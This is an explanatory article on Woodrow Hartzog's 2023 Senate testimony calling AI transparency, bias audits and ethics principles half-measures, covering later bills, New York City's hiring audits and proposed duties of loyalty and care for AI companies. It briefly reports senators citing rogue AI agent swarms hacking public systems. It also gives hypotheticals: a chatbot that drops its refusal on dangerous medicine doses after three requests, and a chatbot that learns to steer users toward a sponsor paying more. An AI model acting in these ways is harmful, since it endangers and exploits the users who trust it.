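# Woodrow Hartzog's September 2023 Senate testimony on AI half-measures and bright-line rules

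## What was the hearing, and why was Hartzog there?

Woodrow Hartzog is a law professor at Boston University who writes about privacy and technology. On 12 September 2023 he testified at "Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence", a hearing of the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He told the senators that the usual ways of governing AI, such as transparency and ethics principles, were "half-measures" that were necessary but not sufficient, and likely to give lawmakers the illusion that they had done enough. He wanted lawmakers to add legal duties for AI companies, liability for the way they design their systems, and bans on some systems. The other two witnesses were Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

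### The hearing

At a subcommittee hearing, senators question sworn witnesses in short rounds and publish the result, which can build support for a bill or expose its flaws. Both chambers of Congress must still pass the bill before it can become law, and the president can veto it. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, calls the hearing and the two before it "a means to that end", meaning legislation. He had opened the series with a computer-made copy of his own voice reading a text that ChatGPT had written.

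The session lasted a little over two hours, and seven senators attended all or part of it. Technology executives were due to meet senators privately the next day at a forum that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had arranged. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thanked Smith for taking questions in public. He directed all his questions to Smith, mostly about children's use of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, lost jobs and the company's business in China. Each of the other six senators asked Hartzog at least one question.

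### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Before the hearing, on 8 September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had announced a "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). It was a short list of what a future law should contain, with no definitions or statutory language.

Blumenthal outlined the proposed framework in his opening statement. Companies engaged in high-risk AI development would need a licence. An independent oversight body with AI expertise would administer the rules and enforce them alongside other agencies. National security measures would stop China, Russia and other adversaries from using American technology to interfere in elections or violate human rights. Companies would have to be open about the limits and uses of their models, which for Blumenthal included watermarks on AI output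 and access to data for researchers. Companies would also be liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or endangered the public. He wanted federal enforcement, a role for state attorneys general, and "private rights of action", which let the people harmed sue.

Under the text that Senator Blumenthal's office published, licensing would cover sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. They called for direct prohibitions on explicit deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual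 abuse material, and election interference. People would also get notice when an AI system makes a decision about them, a right to human review, and control over how companies use their personal data.

At the hearing, Hartzog applauded the framework for using many different tools, but he agreed with it only in part. The clearest difference was over facial recognition, which the senators would have licensed and Hartzog thought the law should forbid.

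Both senators argued from the history of social media. Hawley said Congress had "basically outsourced" social media to the biggest corporations, and he called the outcome nearly an unmitigated disaster. Blumenthal told colleagues who thought existing law was enough that nobody treats airline safety rules as a reason to do without rules for medical devices.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said senators were "not nearly ready" to craft a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose, and he expected baby steps. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed for definitions that were still missing. He asked whether the law would cover whichever models were strongest at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. He also asked whether the licence would be held by the company that trains a model, the one that sells it, or the one that uses it. Smith answered that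 it should mostly be a licence to deploy, and he compared it to aviation, where the regulator certifies a new Boeing aircraft before an airline may fly it. He had no answer on the threshold, except that many people were working on it. Dally preferred to regulate models according to their application, since an error in a model that determines a medical procedure matters far more than an error in one that sets a building's temperature.

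### The two company witnesses

Smith backed the framework almost without reservation, calling it "a very strong and positive step in the right direction". He asked for licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and for an independent agency with real oversight powers. He also wanted "safety brakes", like the circuit breaker in a house, on any AI system that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid or water supply. The only addition he suggested was more attention to what AI could do for medicine, education and government services. Under questioning, he said licensing would not be enough for every problem, so agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would need to learn to assess AI themselves.

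Dally was more guarded, saying that many uses of AI already fall under the laws of their sectors, so high-risk sectors could have enhanced licensing "when necessary" while less dangerous applications got lighter rules. He told the senators that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality", meaning a system with broad human-like ability that escapes human control. When Blumenthal pressed him, he explained that an AI model only turns inputs into outputs, and that it can't do grievous harm as long as a person stands between its output and the world. That argument depends on companies keeping the person there. His written statement was more cautious than his spoken remarks. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in a summary that Conventus Law published, quotes him as warning that frontier models, the most advanced of their time, may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect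 new capabilities", and as arguing against releasing them before they are safe.

Smith agreed with Hartzog before Hartzog had spoken, saying that this was not a time for half-measures. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, was less sure what the phrase meant for something as ubiquitous as AI. Smith conceded that somebody would have to define a full measure and a half-measure, but bet that everyone could agree half-measures were not good enough. That agreement committed him to nothing specific. Late in the hearing, Hartzog defined a half-measure as one that is insufficient, gives an illusion of progress, and "doesn't really disrupt the business model and the financial incentives" behind the harm. A technology company could accept licences and safety brakes and still object to disrupting its business model.

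### Hartzog's work before the hearing

Hartzog came to AI from privacy law, and his Senate testimony drew on three themes from his earlier work. His book *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018) is about the design of new technologies and who controls that design. He had written several articles on trust with Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, including "Taking Trust Seriously in Privacy Law" (2016) and "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law". He and the philosopher Evan Selinger had also argued that face surveillance can never be deployed safely.

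The half-measures argument was three months old by the time of the hearing. Hartzog was a fellow of the Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law at Washington University, which Richards co-directs. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, had asked the public how to make AI systems accountable, with audits and assessments prominent among the options. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023) replied on 12 June in *Comments of the Cordell Institute on AI Accountability*, which made two main arguments. The first was that a "myopic focus" on transparency, bias mitigation and ethics was insufficient, because such rules give the appearance of governance without holding anyone liable for harm. They considered audits and certifications procedural substitutes for those same three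 aims. The second was that regulation should be substantive as well as procedural, and should rest above all on flexible consumer protection law, such as prohibitions on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices.

Hartzog repeated much of this in September, including the image of rules "woven together" as a regulatory fabric that would strengthen audits and certifications. But the emphasis changed. In the abstract of their June comments, the three authors recommend consumer protection standards because they are technology-neutral, meaning they don't single out any particular technology. In September, Hartzog named particular technologies and asked Congress to ban them.

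### What he told the senators

Hartzog's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023) argues that lawmakers must go beyond half-measures to ensure that AI systems, and the people and companies deploying them, are "worthy of our trust". He made three recommendations. First, lawmakers should accept that AI systems are not neutral and hold developers accountable for design choices, for instance through product liability law on defective designs. Second, they should limit abuses of power with substantive rules, chiefly duties of loyalty (not acting against people who trust you and are exposed to your power), care (taking reasonable steps to avoid harming others) and confidentiality (not disclosing or misusing what you learn in trust). Third, they should resist the "inevitability narrative", his name for the claim that AI systems will come whatever lawmakers do, by adopting bright-line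 rules, which forbid or require a stated act with no case-by-case weighing. He did not want lawmakers to ban AI "en masse".

Hartzog's third recommendation contradicted Dally, who told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Hartzog had written that with AI "the toothpaste is never out of the tube".

Hartzog filed written testimony for the hearing and gave a much shorter oral statement there. The two have the same thesis and three recommendations but differ in several details.

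| | Written testimony | Oral statement |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 14 pages, with footnotes | A speech of a few minutes |
| Half-measures | Transparency, bias mitigation, ethical principles, individual control | Transparency, bias mitigation, ethical principles |
| Practices to prohibit | Emotion recognition; remote biometric identification in social spaces; unconstrained facial recognition; predictive policing; social scoring; fully automated hiring and firing | Emotion recognition; biometric surveillance in public spaces; predictive policing; social scoring |
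| Personal data | Prohibit most secondary uses and disclosures to third parties | Limit harmful secondary uses and disclosures |
| Licensing and a new federal agency | Offered as options | Absent |
| Help for enforcement | Protection for researchers and whistleblowers; more staff and money for the Federal Trade Commission | Absent |

Most of this is probably due to a lack of time. The half-measure he dropped from the speech was individual control, which means giving people consent rights and ownership over their data and leaving them to protect themselves. He had added it to his list since June, so the spoken list matches the one in the Cordell comments.

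Hartzog listed fewer prohibitions aloud than in his written testimony, but he still wanted to ban facial recognition. When Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about surveillance in China and Iran, he said that facial recognition and certain kinds of biometric surveillance were "fundamentally dangerous" and that the law should prohibit them outright. He considered a ban on biometric surveillance in public and on emotion recognition the minimum. The ban on fully automated hiring and firing appeared only in the written testimony. It is less clear whether he softened his position on personal data. The written testimony called for prohibiting "most" secondary uses, meaning uses beyond the purpose for which a company collected the data, while aloud he spoke of limiting the harmful ones, which is a much weaker demand.

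The contents page of the printed record lists a third item under Hartzog's name, his responses to written questions. They begin on page 70, and the next entry starts on page 105, so they may be more than twice as long as the testimony.

### What became of the framework

Blumenthal said at the hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but no law was passed that year. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports at the time that the framework would become the basis of a bill. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still describes the framework as a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which draws on a copy from September 2024.

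The two senators later pursued parts of their 2023 plan in separate bills. In July 2025 Senator Hawley's office announced the first in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). It kept the 2023 proposal for private lawsuits but limited it to personal data and copyrighted works that companies use to train AI. That September the senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which came closest to the licensing plan. MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems before deployment for tests of whether someone could turn them into weapons or whether humans could lose control of them, and would face penalties if they did not comply. The Department of Energy would gather the evidence. The energy secretary would also develop a permanent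 evaluation framework, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill kept the 2023 plan's testing before release but assigned it to an existing department instead of an independent licensing body.

A year later the senators were still asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports a letter in which they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems, and told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hartzog had made a similar complaint about self-regulation, though he had talked more about surveillance and manipulation than about hacking. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and there was also opposition outside it. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI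 before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three AI bills with no timetable for a vote, including Hawley's and one from Kennedy, who had predicted baby steps.

Senate negotiators briefly revived the idea of liability, debating whether to make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for the federal courts, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Hartzog had asked for something similar in 2023. Within three weeks, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers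 say* that Hawley and a new partner, Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's stance as at odds with much of his party and with the White House. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

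## Why did he call transparency, bias audits and ethics principles half-measures?

Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether Congress should ban election deepfakes or require people to disclose them. Hartzog was nervous about banning political speech, but he also worried that disclosure alone would be a half-measure. He defined a half-measure as something that is necessary but not sufficient, is likely to give an illusion of progress, and doesn't threaten the business model. He called the last part "the pivotal point".

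Hartzog's written testimony leaves that part out of the definition, but it does describe how companies respond to such rules. He wrote that they treat audits, assessments and certifications as a box-checking exercise and continue their surveillance-based business unchanged. He never asked lawmakers to drop audits or disclosure. In his view, an audit is a half-measure when the law requires nothing else, and it is much more useful when the company is also liable for the harm it does.

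### Transparency

Hartzog accepted that people have a right to know the basis for an AI system's decisions about them, but he objected that knowing how a system works doesn't give anyone the power to change it. A job applicant who learns that software rejected her still needs a rule against what the software did and someone with the authority to enforce it.

He relied here on a 2018 article by the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose ten limits of transparency he summarised in a footnote. They argued that disclosure changes nothing if nobody can process the information and act on it, or if the people in charge don't fear exposure. A company can also publish so much that the damaging facts are hard to find among the harmless ones. Transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and compare systems, and some machine-learning systems are so large and fast that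 even the people who built them can't explain them. Ananny and Crawford also found little evidence that transparency creates trust. Witnesses and lawmakers that week nonetheless strongly emphasised transparency as a way to build trust in AI, according to the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*.

Senator Kennedy asked about labels, the simplest kind of transparency, and whether people have a right to know that content came from AI. Dally and Smith said yes in most cases, though Smith made an exception for text that a person drafts with AI and then makes their own. Hartzog said it depended on the context, but that the answer was "absolutely yes" for people who are vulnerable to generative AI. When Kennedy pressed him for a straight answer, he said yes, in a lot of contexts. Kennedy also wanted people to know who owned the AI. Hartzog agreed with Smith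 that this would sometimes be right, but that some anonymous speech deserves protection. Kennedy and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had a bill that would require both disclosures.

Hartzog's hesitation with Kennedy had little to do with half-measures. He said only later, to Blumenthal, that a label on a fake video does nothing about the advertising business that helps the video spread.

### Bias mitigation

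Hartzog called AI systems "notoriously and perhaps inevitably biased" and supported efforts to reduce that bias. But he considered this a half-measure because people disagree about what fairness is, and because a system that works equally well for everybody can still be used to harm them.

A made-up example shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Suppose an employer uses a test to predict which applicants would quit within a year, and rejects those it flags. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 would quit in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, the test flags 80% of those who would quit and mistakenly flags 20% of those who would stay.

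| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would quit | 50 | 20 |
| Would stay | 50 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| All flagged | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The test has the same error rates in both groups, which is one common definition of fairness. But half of the flagged people in group B lose the job by mistake, compared with a fifth in group A. Group A could also object, because the test passes only 50 of its members, compared with 68 of group B's.

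The employer could cut the false-positive rate in group B to 5%, which would leave 4 wrong flags there instead of 16 and make flags right 80% of the time in both groups. But the test would then be four times as likely to reject a loyal applicant from group A as one from group B. As long as the groups quit at different rates and the test wrongly flags some people, it can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags, so somebody has to choose between them.

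Hartzog wanted lawmakers to choose how fairness is defined, because he expected companies to pick whatever definition suited them. He quoted the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman, who wrote that choosing a mathematical definition of fairness is a political act. This is a good argument against self-regulation but a weak one against bias audits, since a legislature could choose a definition and require companies to test for it.

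His second reason is that a less biased system is more attractive to powerful people, who can use it to "dominate, damage, misinform, manipulate, and discriminate". In *Soap dispensers and Skynet*, Grossman gives the example of a face recognition system that engineers improve to work better on non-white faces and that somebody then uses to watch those same people. She also reports a case from Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. An algorithm meant to help hospitals predict which patients would benefit from extra care favoured white patients. Its supplier replied that it had accurately predicted the cost of care, as the hospital had asked. Narayanan thought hospitals should have to use a different model, which he called a question of politics.

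A better choice of what to predict might have removed most of the harm in the hospital case, but accuracy is part of what makes surveillance dangerous. Hartzog's second reason is therefore strong for systems that watch people and much weaker for something like a medical test, where patients mostly want it to work equally well for everyone.

### Ethics principles and individual control

A company can write ethical principles on its own and drop them without penalty. Hartzog expected companies to promise to avoid practices that weren't part of their business model and keep quiet about dubious ones that made money. He cited press reports that technology firms were laying off their ethicists. He also cited law professor Ryan Calo's complaint that companies, government departments and international bodies had all published AI principles while the law had hardly changed. Hartzog thought principles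 could also delay laws by making it look as if someone was already dealing with the problem.

For example, NVIDIA announced on the day of the hearing that it was endorsing the Biden White House's voluntary commitments on AI, and Dally told the senators this was part of the company's commitment to safety.

As an example of individual control, Smith told Hawley that Microsoft let people see, correct and delete the information it held about them, even though US law did not require it. Hartzog thought such rights could backfire because people face too many choices and companies design those choices. He cited research on "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards what the company wants, including a study that crawled 11,000 shopping websites. He was also sceptical of giving people ownership of their data or likeness, because ownership helps only when somebody can identify the misuse and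 transferring ownership would put it right.

Even well-informed individual choices may not produce a good result for society. One person's refusal to share data does little to stop a company from training a system on everyone else's data and then using that system on the person who refused. Hartzog wanted the law to protect people "regardless of what they choose". The research on dark patterns supports his point about manipulation, but it doesn't show that consent and deletion rights never help, so he went too far in calling control over personal information "an impossible illusion".

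### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, is the nearest thing to a test of Hartzog's view of audits. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

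Few employers published audit reports or notices at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, researchers had found 116 audits.

These low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has no tool it covers. This uncertainty is the "null compliance" in the paper's title.

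The city also had trouble identifying violations. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. The city struggled most to enforce the law against employers that did not disclose their use of AI.

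The audits also compare results only by race and sex, so an employer can comply without checking for bias by age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process.

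*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), written by employees of a company that sells AI audits, describes a flaw in how the city proposed to measure bias in tools that give each candidate a score. The city would compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Two groups could match on that measure even if one of them had nearly all the highest scores. If the employer interviewed only the top tenth of candidates, the other group would get almost no interviews, yet the audit would show no bias. According to Grossman, Narayanan had a more basic complaint, that nobody tracks new hires for five years to see whether the software picks good employees.

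Hartzog's account fits much of this. New York's law looked like accountability, but employers could satisfy it without changing their tools. The record is weaker evidence about audits in general, because the city barely enforced the law. A supporter of audits could fairly answer that nobody has tried a version with a pass mark, a wider scope and an active regulator. These studies also did not follow employers before and after an audit, so they can't show whether a bad result led anyone to fix or abandon a tool. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the clearest response to an audit, which came from the city itself when it agreed to adopt most of the recommendations in the Comptroller's review.

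The evidence that a public audit can change what companies do is better outside hiring. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which Hartzog cites. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A year later Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again. All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, did much worse.

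So audits can work without a law, at least when researchers name the companies and engineers can fix the fault. Hartzog could correctly reply that the companies ended up with better products for analysing faces and that nobody had asked whether they should sell them.

### Is the label too vague?

Senator Hirono doubted what the phrase meant because, she said, other regulators already cover many of the activities in which people use AI. She also worried about unintended consequences. Blumenthal nevertheless ended the session by calling for "full measures, not half measures". He wanted to license Smith's company, yet he and Smith could both use the phrase comfortably, so it had little specific meaning.

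Hartzog gave his definition in reply to her question. The part about the business model is helpful because lawmakers can ask of any proposal whether a company would have to give up conduct that makes it money. A watermark on AI-generated video would usually fail that test, while limits on surveillance advertising would pass.

The other two parts are less useful. Almost any single rule is necessary but not sufficient, including the bans Hartzog wanted. A ban on emotion recognition, for example, does nothing about biased hiring software. He also did not say how much disruption is enough. A licence requirement that delays a product by a month costs the company some money but may leave its business model intact.

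Commentators interpreted the phrase differently. In the week of the hearing, Zweifel-Keegan singled out Hartzog's testimony in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and read it mildly, as saying that transparency and ethics are half-measures when there are no legal protections behind them. At a later meeting of privacy law scholars, Grossman heard the harsher complaint that half-measures also weaken the political will to pass anything stronger. That claim about politics needs its own evidence, because a weak law can also be the first step towards a strong one.

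Hartzog expanded the testimony into an essay for the *Florida Law Review*, published in January 2026. In a 2025 draft, *Against AI Half Measures*, he, Richards and colleagues are scornful of official committees that study AI, and they list many bills from 2024 that would create more of them. But they concede, as an exception, that a working group in Connecticut helped produce a substantial bill on high-risk AI, which the state senate passed in April 2024.

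The essay also widens the categories. It groups bias mitigation under "incremental technical improvement", alongside privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use or share data while revealing less about individuals. The co-authors object to both because better engineering won't protect the people a system is used on if its purpose is harmful. They count ethics principles as one kind of "self-imposed standards" and put the study committees under that heading too, although legislatures, rather than companies, create those committees.

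Hartzog and colleagues then rank the half-measures. They call transparency and technical improvements "foundational and stackable", meaning that lawmakers can build on them, and self-imposed standards "ineffective". This is clearer than the testimony, which had called all four approaches vital, but the draft is inconsistent. A few pages later they say that voluntary ethics codes are worthwhile, and in the introduction they even call for "meaningful AI Half Measures", by which they mean the strong rules they favour.

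Hartzog and his co-authors respond to people who think they oppose procedure by asking lawmakers who propose a disclosure rule to explain what they want to see, how seeing it will lead to understanding, and how understanding will lead to change. New York's law specifies what must be disclosed but provides almost no way for disclosure to lead to change. They find the same gap in a 2023 California law that requires the state to list its high-risk automated systems and describe the measures in place, "if any", to reduce bias, since an agency with no such measures can comply by saying so.

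### The White House accord of 2026

The largest recent set of self-imposed standards is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

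Hartzog defined half-measures three years before the accord, so applying his definition to it is an inference. The first part of the definition fits the accord easily. He called audits necessary, and safety teams are hard to object to, but a voluntary accord carries no legal penalty for a company that ignores what its auditor or staff find.

The White House's AI accord also risks creating an illusion of oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms in part as "police yourselves", while the White House can tell the public that auditors will be monitoring the models. It is too early to say whether the accord will replace a law or lead to one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

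The business model is the hardest part to judge. The companies will hire their own auditors, and their promise of controls, audits and board reviews does not oblige them to stop selling a profitable system, so the accord looks like a half-measure. That would begin to change if the January standards let an auditor or a safety team delay a release, because a bad finding would then cost the company money.

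## What duties did he want the law to impose on AI companies?

Hartzog wanted harmful conduct to cost AI companies money. His argument starts from the premise that a technology's design makes some acts easier and others harder. He therefore rejected the common view that the law should punish people who misuse AI and leave its designers alone, which he summed up as "there are no bad AI systems, only bad AI system users." Facial recognition makes people easier to watch, which gives power to the watcher. Social media makes attention easier to get, which helps anyone who wants to spread falsehoods on a large scale. Generative AI makes writing easier, even when the writing is a school essay meant to build a student's skills.

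Hartzog is right that design matters, but courts also need a way to decide which designs are unacceptable. A kitchen knife makes stabbing easier, yet courts don't normally hold its maker responsible. He therefore pointed lawmakers to two existing legal theories under which a designer or supplier can be responsible.

### Liability for design

The first theory is defective design, from product liability law. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit has it, unlike a mistake in manufacturing a single unit. In many US states, the injured person has to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give dangerous advice about doses of a medicine but gives in whenever a user asks three times. An injured user could argue that the company should have built it to keep refusing, and having published an audit would not be a defence.

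The second theory comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A company can break that ban by supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, even if it deceives nobody itself. A firm that sold a voice-cloning tool with ready-made scripts for impersonating a bank would be an obvious target.

In their later essay, Hartzog and colleagues illustrate this kind of liability with the FTC's case against Kochava, a company that sold precise location data. The agency argued that buyers could trace people's visits to sensitive places and expose them to stigma, discrimination or violence. In May 2023 a federal judge in Idaho found the theory plausible, but ruled that the complaint as it then stood did not allege that consumers were suffering or likely to suffer such harm. A supplier can therefore be held responsible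 in principle for what its customers might do, but such a case is hard to prove.

Dally preferred to regulate the use of AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Ossoff that people who can't create models in the United States will create them elsewhere. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked Hartzog whether Congress should focus on generative AI's design or its outputs. Hartzog wanted both, but thought lawmakers had neglected design. Dally's objection is stronger against limits on building models than against design liability, because Americans could sue a company that sold them a defective chatbot wherever it had trained the model.

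### Loyalty, care and confidentiality

American law already imposes duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on doctors and lawyers, who know much more than their patients and clients and could take advantage of them. Hartzog wanted similar duties for the companies that build and deploy AI systems. He called these duties "non-negotiable", which presumably means a company couldn't escape them through its terms of service.

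The duties would apply when one side of a relationship has more information and power and the other has to trust it. Hartzog and his co-authors want these duties to be stronger the more exposed a person is, so a company that advises people about illness would owe them more than one that recommends films.

A company breaks the duty of loyalty by "self-dealing", which means using its advantage over a trusting person to benefit itself at that person's expense. The person may not need to show any further injury. In fiduciary law, which governs people who manage others' affairs, some rules forbid conflicts of interest even when nobody has lost anything. The co-authors think this would help people who sue over misuse of their data, because federal courts have become stricter about what counts as harm. Judges applying a new law might disagree.

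A company breaches the duty of care if it fails to do what a reasonable company would have done about a risk, whether or not it gains from the harm. Confidentiality gets the least attention. The essay has separate parts on loyalty and care but mentions confidentiality only alongside them, and the closest the testimony comes to a detailed confidentiality rule is its proposed ban on most disclosures of personal data to third parties.

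How far the duty of loyalty extends is also unclear. In the testimony, Hartzog wanted companies to owe it to people "made vulnerable" to those using AI systems, which could include almost anyone. But the essay defends such duties partly on the ground that people enter the relationships voluntarily. A job applicant doesn't choose the employer's screening software, and nobody expects the employer to put her interests ahead of its own. Loyalty therefore suits a chatbot that gives advice much better than hiring software or a surveillance camera, where a duty of care or an outright ban would have to provide most of the protection.

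### A chatbot with a conflict of interest

A hypothetical example shows how the duties differ from disclosure and consent. A health chatbot recommends knee supports. The maker of a poorer support pays the chatbot company $10 per sale, and the maker of a better one pays $1. Both supports are safe and cost the user the same, but the poorer one wears out sooner. The company earns ten times as much per sale by recommending the poorer support.

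| Rule | What the company must do | Can it still recommend the poorer support? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users about the commissions | Yes |
| Consent | Get users to accept sponsored advice | Yes, after they click "I agree" |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm | Probably, because the support is safe |
| Duty of loyalty | Not profit at the user's expense | No |

Disclosure would help users who read the notice and go elsewhere. But the company would still earn more from the poorer support than from the better support unless at least 900 of the 1,000 users left. Consent has the same weakness.

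The duty of care would matter more if the poorer support were dangerous for people with bad circulation. The company would then have to warn those users or stop recommending the support to them, even if both products paid the same commission.

The duty of loyalty would cover the chatbot's design as well as each recommendation. Engineers could train the chatbot to maximise revenue per conversation, and it could learn to favour the $10 product without anyone at the company deciding to cheat anyone. To comply, the company could recommend the better support and accept $1,000, or arrange equal commissions. A very strict law might forbid unequal commissions, since they tempt the company even when its advice is good. A separate duty of confidentiality would stop the company from telling an insurer about a user's bad knee.

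Only loyalty makes the company give up the extra $9,000, so by Hartzog's own test it is more than a half-measure.

### Loyalty to users and duties to shareholders

Shareholders would rather keep the $9,000, and the best-known objection centers on that conflict. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen responded to Jack Balkin, a law professor who had proposed that "information fiduciaries" such as Facebook, Google and Twitter owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Khan and Pozen agreed that the law should intervene against dominant platforms but doubted that imposing these duties was the right way to do it.

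Directors of a public company already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its investors. In *Symposium*, a law and politics blog post summarising their argument, Khan and Pozen added that Facebook has little economic reason to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers. They didn't see how to resolve the conflict in users' favour without dismantling advertising based on people's behaviour, a step Balkin had ruled out.

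They also thought the comparison with doctors was poor. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient and uses professional judgement on the patient's behalf. Facebook mainly gives people access to a network, and doesn't need to track them across the internet to do so. Patients are also supposed to understand the basic terms of their treatment, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests.

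Their greatest worry was that a duty of loyalty would itself be a half-measure, in Hartzog's terms, because it might make people complacent about the power of large platforms and take the place of stronger reforms.

The fullest answer to the point about shareholders is Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). Tuch, a colleague of Richards at Washington University, argues that corporate law requires directors to keep their company within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, directors could not break it to increase profits. Financial companies already work this way. Goldman Sachs often acts as a fiduciary for its customers while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders, and the same is true of the asset manager BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for customers at the end of 2020.

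This reply is convincing. Many laws cost shareholders money, and directors still have to obey them.

Advertising is a harder case. Tuch replies that a company's temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty, but he accepts that a strict duty might force a company to make major changes to its business and lose some income. He thinks those changes could be desirable. Hartzog similarly called loyalty "the most direct way to target business models" that betray people's trust. He didn't share Balkin's wish to preserve the business model, so the threat to that model is not an objection to his version of the duty.

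Khan and Pozen's political worry is more serious. Legislators who are unwilling to restrict behavioural advertising openly may also be unwilling to pass a duty strong enough to end it. If they passed a weak one, companies could advertise their loyalty while changing very little. Hartzog's answer was to combine the duty with specific prohibitions and other rules, which would help if Congress passed the whole package.

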